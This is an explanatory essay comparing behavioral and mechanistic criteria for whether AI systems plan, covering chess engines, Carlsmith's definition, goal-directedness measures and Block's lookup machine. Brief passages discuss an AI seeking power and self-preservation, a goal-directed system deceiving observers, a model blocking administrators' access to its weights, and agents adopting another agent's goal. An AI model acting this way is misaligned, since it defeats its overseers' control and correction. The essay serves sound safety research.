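# Behavioral and mechanistic criteria for deciding whether an AI system plans

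## What planning is, and two ways to decide whether a system does it

Planning means choosing what to do by working out what different actions would lead to. AI researchers use the word for what route-finding software, game-playing programs, robots and language models that carry out long tasks on a computer do. They have no agreed test for whether a system plans. Some judge by what the system does and others by what happens inside it, and they can reach different conclusions about the same system.

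AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, searches through possible continuations of the game before each move. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as does the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the network guides which moves the search explores and estimates the likely result from each position it reaches. The search visits moves with better prospects more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Most people would readily call this planning.

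Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess program that explores no continuations. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess, used Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, and trained a network to reproduce those estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. On 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counts only if the whole sequence of moves is right, it solved 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Memorizing positions cannot explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

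This second program's puzzle solutions look like the work of a planner, since it gives up a piece now and delivers checkmate some moves later. Yet it never examines the later position. It also sometimes drifts between winning lines without finishing the game, which a planner probably would not do. This happens because Stockfish's estimates put every forced win at 100%, so the network has no basis for preferring a checkmate in three moves to one in five. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them scored above 99%. The program's rating against humans therefore seems to include some help from a searching engine in games the network was already winning.

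### The basic terms, in chess

A system's policy is the rule, however implemented, that maps what it observes to what it does. In chess, a policy maps a position to a move. AlphaZero's policy in this sense is the network and the search together, although chess programmers also use "policy network" for the part of the network that suggests moves.

A world model is information inside a system about what would follow from different actions. AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of chess, which determine the position after any move. MuZero, its successor, learned its own model of each game. The network of Ruoss and colleagues holds less detailed information, which links a move directly to a chance of winning without specifying the positions in between. It is debatable whether this counts as a world model.

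Search means generating several candidate actions or sequences of actions, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the evaluations. Look-ahead is broader, since it means using information about future states or moves to choose the current move, with or without comparing alternatives. A chess player who sees a checkmate in two and plays its first move has looked ahead, even if she considered no alternatives.

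The searchless program is a borderline case, because scoring some thirty legal moves and taking the best is already a comparison of candidates, one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues say that it uses no explicit search because it doesn't generate and evaluate sequences of moves. They also trained versions that output a move directly, without comparing scores. In tests with a small network, the direct version solved 65.7% of puzzles and the scoring version 83.3%. They attribute the gap largely to the direct version's much smaller training set. They call the general approach amortized planning, which means using a learned direct mapping to reproduce the results of planning, without planning at the time of action. Stockfish does the computationally intensive search once, when it labels the training data, and the network then approximates the results with less computation.

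The last term is the training distribution, the range of situations on which a system was trained. A new position can still lie within it. Almost every chess game soon reaches a board that nobody has seen before, but the board still resembles others from human games. A position with six queens on each side, or a game in which knights move differently, would lie outside the training distribution. If someone gave a program that searches the new rule for knights, it could at least work out which positions can arise. A learned mapping from boards to scores has no obvious place to put such a rule. Two programs that play equally well on ordinary boards may therefore differ in how well they play outside the training distribution, which is a large part of why people care how a program produces good moves.

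### Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith's main example is familiar human thinking, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is closer to a reflex than to planning. He chose the word "planning" partly because people readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm the food, but would hardly say that it is planning to.

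He breaks this kind of thinking into two parts:

- (a) The system uses a model of the world that relates actions to outcomes.
- (b) It selects the actions whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria.

Some algorithms do both (a) and (b) explicitly, for example by searching over sequences of actions or by reasoning backwards from a desired end. People dispute whether humans really do anything like this, but Carlsmith sets that dispute aside. He requires only that a system do something "close enough" to (a) and (b) to justify similar predictions of its behavior, and he does not require a specific algorithm or form of representation. If actually planning differs from behaving just as a planner would, he stipulates that the difference does not affect prediction.

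He says he assumes little else. The system need not contain an explicitly represented objective function (a formula that scores outcomes), and it need not be helpful to describe the system as maximizing expected utility, the standard formal model of a rational agent. The system may plan only sometimes, and its objectives may be complicated, short-term or changeable. It can consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. An observer may find it hard to tell whether a system plans, so failing to detect planning does not show that it is absent. Rohin Shah, summarizing the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), called the definition very broad and noted that a system can meet it without running a literal planning algorithm, and that humans probably meet it this way.

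Carlsmith's verdicts on particular systems give the definition some shape.

| Verdict | Systems |
|---|---|
| Plan | MuZero, AlphaZero, AlphaGo and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars |
| Do not plan | Thermostats, bottlecaps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill, robots that twitch at random |
| Unclear | AlphaStar, systems like GPT-3 |

Forest fires are on the list because they bring about one kind of outcome fairly reliably, which is enough for some looser definitions of agency. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft with flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith left open whether it comes close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on that basis. GPT-3 was a large language model trained to predict human text. Carlsmith wrote that such a model might do something like planning as it produces its output,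 but that the output alone would not necessarily show it. A language model that writes an excellent business plan when prompted does not qualify as planning unless it writes the plan to promote its objectives.

In a later essay, Carlsmith turned this last remark into a distinction between agentic planning and planning-driven behavior. Agentic planning is the capability to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria, and execute them. Planning-driven behavior is the use of that capability on a particular occasion. A language model may be able to plan and still not choose its words by predicting their effects and comparing them with those of the alternatives. People, too, can plan but often act without planning. Because it refers to searching over plans, this definition is slightly closer to describing a process than the 2021 wording, "close enough."

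### Why the question matters

The question matters because of instrumental convergence, the claim that planners with many different goals would all find power useful, since money, computing resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. The claim seems to concern systems that weigh consequences, because a system that never takes into account what power would bring has no such reason to seek it.

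Carlsmith explicitly includes planning in his version of the argument. He considers a highly capable system that plans in pursuit of problematic objectives and models the world well enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. He argues that, by default, we should expect such a system to seek power its designers did not intend it to have, on at least some of the inputs it could receive. Power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, and a system that plans can recognize this and act on it. The usual list of convergent goals, which goes back to Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, includes self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources.

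Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's original statement conflates the claim that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. He adds that arguments from the first claim to the second often assume that artificial agents are well modeled as having goals and optimizing for them, which may not be obvious. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the thesis using decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. He argues that its predictive use may be limited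 because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing the agent's final goals, though the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Carlsmith has since written that he left the idea too amorphous in some of his earlier work, and that all of a system's options and motivations must be considered together. All of these positions concern agents that choose among options based on their goals.

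### Two criteria

Under the behavioral criterion, a system plans if treating it as a planner predicts its behavior well. Under the mechanistic criterion, which some writers call architectural or structural, a system plans only if its internal processing contains search or represented plans that cause its actions. A represented plan is an internal state, or a written text, that stands for future actions and helps cause them.

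Carlsmith's "close enough" standard belongs mainly with the behavioral criterion, since he requires similarity of prediction. But he does not always apply it. His doubt about AlphaStar is mechanistic: it concerns whether the system represents consequences, rather than how well one can predict its play by treating it as a planner.

AlphaZero meets both criteria. The searchless chess program is harder to classify. Someone who treats it as a planner that wants to win will predict most of its moves, but will go wrong in won positions where it delays finishing the game. It may meet the mechanistic criterion even though its makers gave it no tree search, because something like a search could in principle unfold from one layer of the network to the next without anyone having programmed it. Ruoss and colleagues raise this possibility, and found that deeper networks played better up to about 16 layers.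 That improvement could come from an internal search or from a larger stock of rules of thumb, and telling these apart requires looking inside the network.

### Reading and changing a network's internal state

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes new lists to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights are the same for every input, but the activations depend on the input and hold what the network has computed about it so far. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without the tree search. That network has 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can examine what it has stored about a particular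 square, such as h4, at a given layer. The activations are unlabelled, and researchers have two main ways to find out what they represent.

The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from the activations. To test for look-ahead, an investigator collects activations from thousands of positions whose best continuation is known, and trains the probe to predict the best move for the current player's following turn. If the probe succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the activations probably encode that future move. The network may still not use it, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the output.

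Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. In the standard form, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the investigator runs the network on one input and saves the activations. She then runs it on a different input, replaces some activations with the saved ones, and observes the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives an example in which a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator runs the Colosseum sentence again, using the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and word position. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two cases. If nothing changes, the relevant information is somewhere else.

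Jenner and colleagues patch in the opposite direction. They start from a position that Leela solves correctly and make a small change, such as adding or removing one piece, so that a different move is best. They then copy activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. A large drop in the probability of the correct move means that the overwritten activation held information the network needed. They measure the drop in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to about 18%. If the two boards differ in many ways, most activations differ as well, and a large effect is not specific evidence of look-ahead.

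Probing and patching can disagree. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up on Leela, found that probes could read the opponent's coming moves from the activations even where patching gave no conclusive evidence that those moves affected the network's choice. Replacing one activation at a time can miss an effect spread over many parts of the network, so a null result leaves open whether Leela's network uses the opponent's replies to choose its move.

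## Judging by behavior: the intentional stance and its formal measures

Someone who sees a neighbor running toward a bus stop can assume that she wants to catch the bus and believes she still can, and expect her to wave at the driver, without knowing anything about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behavior from assumed beliefs and desires the intentional stance. AI researchers who judge agency by behavior mostly start from this stance, and several have developed numerical measures based on it. They usually measure goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behavior serves some outcome. Planning is one way to produce such behavior, but it may not be the only way.

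### Dennett's three stances

In "True Believers", an essay in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. In the design stance, we ignore those details and assume the thing works as its designers intended. In the intentional stance, we ascribe to the thing the beliefs and desires it ought to have and assume it acts rationally on them.

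To predict a chess program's next move from the physical stance, an observer would calculate voltages in billions of transistors. From the design stance, she would read the source code and work through it by hand. From the intentional stance, she assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then looks for a good move. This is far quicker, and it is the only method available to most opponents, but it won't help her predict what happens if the code has a bug or the computer is damaged.

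Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires. A system ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Humans ought to desire food, comfort, survival and the absence of pain, along with whatever they believe are the best means to these. An observer of an AI system has no standard list of desires to start from, so she has to infer its desires and beliefs together from the same behavior.

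Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance, and that nothing further is needed. He therefore rejects the common view that people really have beliefs while a thermostat only behaves as if it did. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict human society from the physics of its particles, much as an engineer predicts a thermostat's behavior. They would never need to ascribe a belief to anyone, which suggests that having beliefs depends partly on who is observing.

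But Dennett thinks the Martians would miss a real regularity. Suppose they foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes as he phones in an order for shares. Many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett says such a regularity is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete item-by-item record, even if it gets a few items wrong. An observer must take the intentional stance to notice the patterns called beliefs and desires, but how well those patterns predict behavior is an objective matter.

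Dennett allows that brains may contain machinery that corresponds to beliefs and desires, which would help explain why the stance works so well, but he treats this as a separate question to ask once the stance has proved successful. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The survey adds that a mathematical account would need definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to make both measurable.

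### Shimi's case for a behavioral definition

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that goal-directedness should be defined by behavior because of the questions people use the concept to answer: whether advanced AI must be goal-directed, and whether making it less so would make it safer. He reasoned that safety and usefulness depend only on what a system does. If goal-directedness depended on internal structure, two systems could behave identically, and so be equally safe, yet differ in goal-directedness, which would make the concept a poor guide to safety.

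One critic replied in the comments that this does not follow. For example, whether a parcel fits through a slot depends only on its size, and knowing that it contains a bicycle is a good way to predict that it won't fit, but being a bicycle involves much more than size. Similarly, goal-directedness could be a fact about a system's insides that predicts safety because it causes the system's behavior.

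The critic also thought the focus on AI was too narrow. Alignment research aims to build AI that does what humans want, so it also needs an account of human goals, and it is less clear that behavior should define what a person wants. Like a nuclear weapon, a system that isn't goal-directed can still be dangerous if it makes large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop.

Shimi accepted these criticisms except the one about humans, and said he had no conclusive argument for his view. He restated it more modestly in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He argued that people care about a range of possible behaviors, such as pursuing the subgoals that many goals share, and that researchers need a clearer account of that range. Even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce those behaviors. He denied being a behaviorist, because the intentional stance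 ascribes beliefs and desires, and he thought that knowing a system's structure was probably the only practical way to check what it will do.

This version is easier to defend, but it shows how much behavior the original argument assumed. Two systems are equally safe if they behave identically in every situation they could ever meet, but an investigator has a record of only some of those situations. A commenter on the restatement observed that a goal-directed system could act out any behavior for a while, for example to deceive. Shimi replied that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal, but said he wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception before then. Rohin Shah has raised a related concern about predictions for situations unlike any observed so far, which a later section covers.

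### Every behavior maximizes something

A behavioral definition also has to exclude some behavior, and maximizing expected utility does not exclude any. An agent maximizes expected utility if it assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. Coherence arguments give a reason to expect this of advanced AI. An agent whose preferences don't fit any such assignment will, in some situations, do worse by its own standards, for instance by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. According to these arguments, a capable system should tend to avoid such losses and so will come to maximize expected utility, which looks much like pursuing a goal.

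Shah replied in "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" with the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. If its utility function assigns 1 to a history containing exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to every other history, the creature maximizes this function perfectly. The same construction works for any behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the reasoning as two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals.

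Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an argument can matter for forecasts about AI by making some kinds of behavior more likely, even if it rules none out. She adds that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behavior. In her example, an Assistant-Bot negotiating a gym membership ends up giving money away for nothing. An observer could say that it enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But if it prefers having the money and weighs that preference inconsistently across comparisons, it has a reason to change, and its behavior will change too.

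The AI Impacts essay uses two parked cars to show that such preferences can be real. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Grace does not claim that advanced AI will therefore be goal-directed. The pressure toward coherence may be weak, since humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences.

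Her first point does not undermine a behavioral definition of goals. The second relies on facts about how the cars work internally, so someone who defines goals purely by behavior cannot use it. Shah said that he had meant something different from the claim Grace answered. He also agreed in discussion that the triviality objection is weaker if one specifies everything a system would do in other circumstances. A behavioral measure therefore needs either to restrict the goals it considers or to test whether they explain the behavior better than a rival explanation does.

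### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, or as a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description given the system's behavior.

The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. As a device, it reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 situations, and a device assigns one of four moves to each, which allows more than 10^14 different devices. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons. The calculation has four steps:

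1. For each balloon, compute the best moves from every square.
2. Compute how probable the observed path would be for an agent that wants that balloon and makes a best move most of the time. Average over the four balloons and over all possible error rates, to get M_g.
3. Compute how probable the path would be for a device, averaging over all devices and allowing for errors, to get M_d.
4. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

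The table gives the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g for six paths. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
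| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 92% |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would lead to it. The wall-follower's path could be explained by a desire to avoid walls, but a short rule about turning explains it equally well.

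These verdicts depend on which hypotheses the investigator includes. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals. If they hadn't, the agent's number would rise from 30.3 to 92.1, and the path would count as a device's. The random path counts as a device's only because the method has no third option. If the set of devices included every possible computer program, it would include programs that plan, so the device description could never be much worse than the agent one. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take long to run, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective, relative to the observer's knowledge and biases.

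### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two descriptions with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The score measures how much better an observer predicts a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The observer needs a prediction of what a system with that utility function would do, including a system that pursues it badly. For each level of average utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy measures randomness, so this choice adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, the resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β stands for competence. At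 β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. The score is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)],

where p_β(action) is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the system took, n is the number of available actions, and the average runs over the system's real behavior. With several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse stands between two paths, sees which one has cheese, and takes that path 90% of the time. Getting cheese is worth +1 to the mouse, and getting none is worth −1.

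- A random guess gives each path a probability of 1/2, so its average log-probability is ln(1/2), or −0.69.
- The best goal-based prediction gives the cheese path a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.1. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.33.
- The difference is 0.37 nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. It equals ln 2 minus the entropy of a 90/10 choice.

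A prediction that overstates the mouse's competence does worse. If the observer gave the cheese path a probability of 0.99, the heavy penalty for the mouse's occasional errors would reduce the difference to 0.22. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' own example succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

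The score measures how strongly the evidence favors the goal-based prediction over random guessing. At 0.37 nats per choice, ten choices would typically favor it by about 40 to 1, so larger decision problems can yield higher scores. Multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score, and a system that cannot affect a utility function always scores 0 for it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because a negative β predicts its behavior just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases.

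If the investigator doesn't know the goal, she can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The triviality objection applies here too, because every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model using utility functions defined over the text it outputs would not be very informative.

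They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must reach a goal square while wind pushes it toward a cliff. Scores fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, scoring an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 with three squares per edge, and was 18.9 with four. When more policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true one did.

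### Goal-directedness relative to capability

A poor score can reflect inability. A mouse with no sense of smell may want cheese badly and find it only half the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the capabilities it has. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's capabilities − random result).

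A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. For example, suppose a model builds a tower from two blocks. If random choice would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 18 cm with full use of its abilities but reaches 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A less able model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1.

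They gave eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tasks with three to five blocks in a simulated world:

- **Information gathering.** Build the highest possible tower of two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
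- **Plan and execute.** Work out the two towers and build them, although 20% of actions turn into random ones and text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts.
- **Combined.** Do the same without knowing the heights at the start.

To estimate capabilities, they tested each model separately on the parts of these tasks, such as estimating one block's height or listing possible arrangements. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do if it used them fully.

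Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, even with so few blocks, and often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, though their results were too close to 1 to be certain. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

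The experiment tested models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models because they often made up the simulated world's replies. A more lasting problem is that Everitt and colleagues infer capability from behavior too. The score detects effort that a model makes in one setting but not in another, so a model that measured carelessly in both the separate test and the full task would look less capable and could still score 1.

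They also tried measures of persistence. In one, a tower collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. In another, they count how many measurements a model takes before it settles on a height. Psychologists use similar tests on people, but language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so the number of measurements alone cannot show whether a model is persisting deliberately or just repeating itself.

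### No cheese, two mice and the choice of goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test such measures with variations on the mouse example. First they remove the cheese. No path is now better than any other, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search, and they object that every behavior becomes equally goal-directed toward the cheese. MEG gives all of these behaviors a score of 0. This seems right for a measure of evidence, because an observer can't tell from a maze without cheese whether the mouse wants cheese. The score doesn't show that the mouse doesn't want it, and MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

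In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how one models the case. If both choices lead to the same utility, MEG is again 0. They suggest that a measure relative to capability could handle such cases in theory. But in Everitt and colleagues' formula, the best possible result would equal the random result, so the denominator would be zero and the score would be undefined.

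Two mice are harder to assess than one. Suppose each can smell the cheese and see which way the other is going, and they move at the same time. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the causal models behind MEG do not allow. Game theory can handle such loops, but the investigator must then decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The investigator could treat the second mouse as a fixed part of the maze, but her score would hold only until that mouse changed its habits. This limitation matters in practice because AI agents increasingly work alongside people and other agents. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents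 adopted a goal that another agent had supplied.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, for the protein or to keep it from a rival. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same path and get the same score. New tests, such as swapping the cheese, would rule out some of them but not others. The same problem appeared in CliffWorld, where a narrower region predicted the agent better than the true goal region, which the investigators had chosen themselves. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a parallel with a language model that blocks administrators' access to its own weights. It matters a great deal whether the model aims to keep them out or only to finish a task without interruption.

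They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes the fit between a system and the model an observer has chosen for it. Dennett would agree with much of this, since he also holds that several interpretations can predict equally well. But once an observer has fixed the candidate goals, the variables and the situations, she can't choose how well each goal predicts the system's behavior. The cases show that a score means little unless the investigator reports those choices with it.

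Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem remains even when researchers look inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a general detector to find it. The experiment used very simple networks and raw weights, so it is weak evidence about whether probes could read a goal from the activations of a large model.

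### From goals to planning

A high score for a goal is evidence that a system's behavior depends on an outcome in a way that chance, or a given set of simple reactions, would not explain. The score helps predict behavior in similar situations, but it does not establish that the system values the outcome for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. A system can therefore score high for a state that is only a means to a later outcome.

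These three measures do not show whether the system plans. In each, the investigator works out which actions would lead to good results. Orseau and colleagues compute the best route to each balloon, MacDermott and colleagues reason backward from the end of the task, and Everitt and colleagues simulate a model that makes full use of its abilities. The system under test contributes only its actions, so a stored table with the right move for every square would score as high as a program that searches for a route each time, if both made the same moves.

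Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is the policy network of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go well even without tree search. They call it entirely reactive but still think it lends itself to the intentional stance, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is a far simpler description than a long list of weights. The same reasoning probably applies to the searchless chess program of Ruoss and colleagues, so both systems come close to counting as planners under the behavioral criterion.

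MacDermott and colleagues think that an account of a network's learned algorithm could identify its goals more reliably than behavior can, though in 2024 they judged behavioral methods more practical. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches, partly because consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Its behavioral tests vary the environment of a language model agent. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant objects that resembled a goal affected its behavior. The researchers then probed the model's activations for information about the goal, before and after it reasoned about what to do.

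## Judging by mechanism: arguments for requiring internal search or represented plans

Anyone who thinks a route-finding program plans, but a stored table of the same moves doesn't, needs a criterion that refers to what happens inside the system. The best-known argument for such a criterion is about intelligence in general, and its main example is a machine that only looks things up.

### Block's lookup machine

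In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass an hour-long test without thinking. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two parties could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which the second party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a string that begins with all three sentences and types its fourth, and so on. The machine looks for matches in a list without comparing replies by what they would lead to, so it doesn't search in the sense used here.

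Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", yet it would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type within the hour. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, by copying each one's moves onto the other board. Jones's moves are brilliant, but he didn't think of any of them. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block would give more credit to a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, even though people built those methods too.

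Block's argument rules out one way of producing behavior without establishing which others are acceptable. He thinks that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could still be intelligent, and he admits that he can't say much about what "richness" of processing is required for intelligence. Applied to planning, his example supports the claim that a lookup table doesn't plan, but it gives no reason to think that a planner has to search. Some philosophers reject even his conclusion about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine should be judged by its linguistic behavior, not by the nature of its processes.

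### The reply from size

One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, developed this objection using physical limits on storing and transmitting information. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concluded that a memorizing machine could pass only tests lasting a few seconds at most. Block answers the objection by saying that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence should classify every possible machine correctly.

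The size of the table matters more to someone studying an actual AI system. Suppose an agent receives one of 30 possible observations at each step, and the right action depends on the last 20 observations. A table would need an entry for each of the 30^20 (about 3.5 × 10^29) possible sequences. A network with a trillion weights could cover only one sequence in 3.5 × 10^17, even if every weight stored a whole entry. If such a network acts well on sequences chosen at random, it must be using regularities to compute its actions.

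But the computation can be very simple. In notes for a university course on AI, Pollett (2022) describes the field's key challenge as getting rational behavior from "a smallish program rather than a vast table". One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room world that can see which room it is in and whether the floor is dirty. That makes four possible observations, so a table covering every sequence of 20 observations would need about 1.1 trillion entries. The robot can instead follow three rules, without predicting or comparing anything: if the floor is dirty, clean it; otherwise, if in the left room, go right; otherwise, go left.

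The size reply therefore rules out the table but leaves open many possibilities between three rules and a full search, including the searchless chess program of Ruoss and colleagues. The reply also depends on the task. If only the latest observation matters, a table needs just 30 entries and is practical.

Block points out that anyone who adds a resource limit to a behavioral definition has already accepted part of his view, since the limit restricts what goes on inside the system. This seems right for definitions. But an investigator who accepts the mechanistic criterion can still treat good behavior from a small system as evidence that it uses more than a lookup table.

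### Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer

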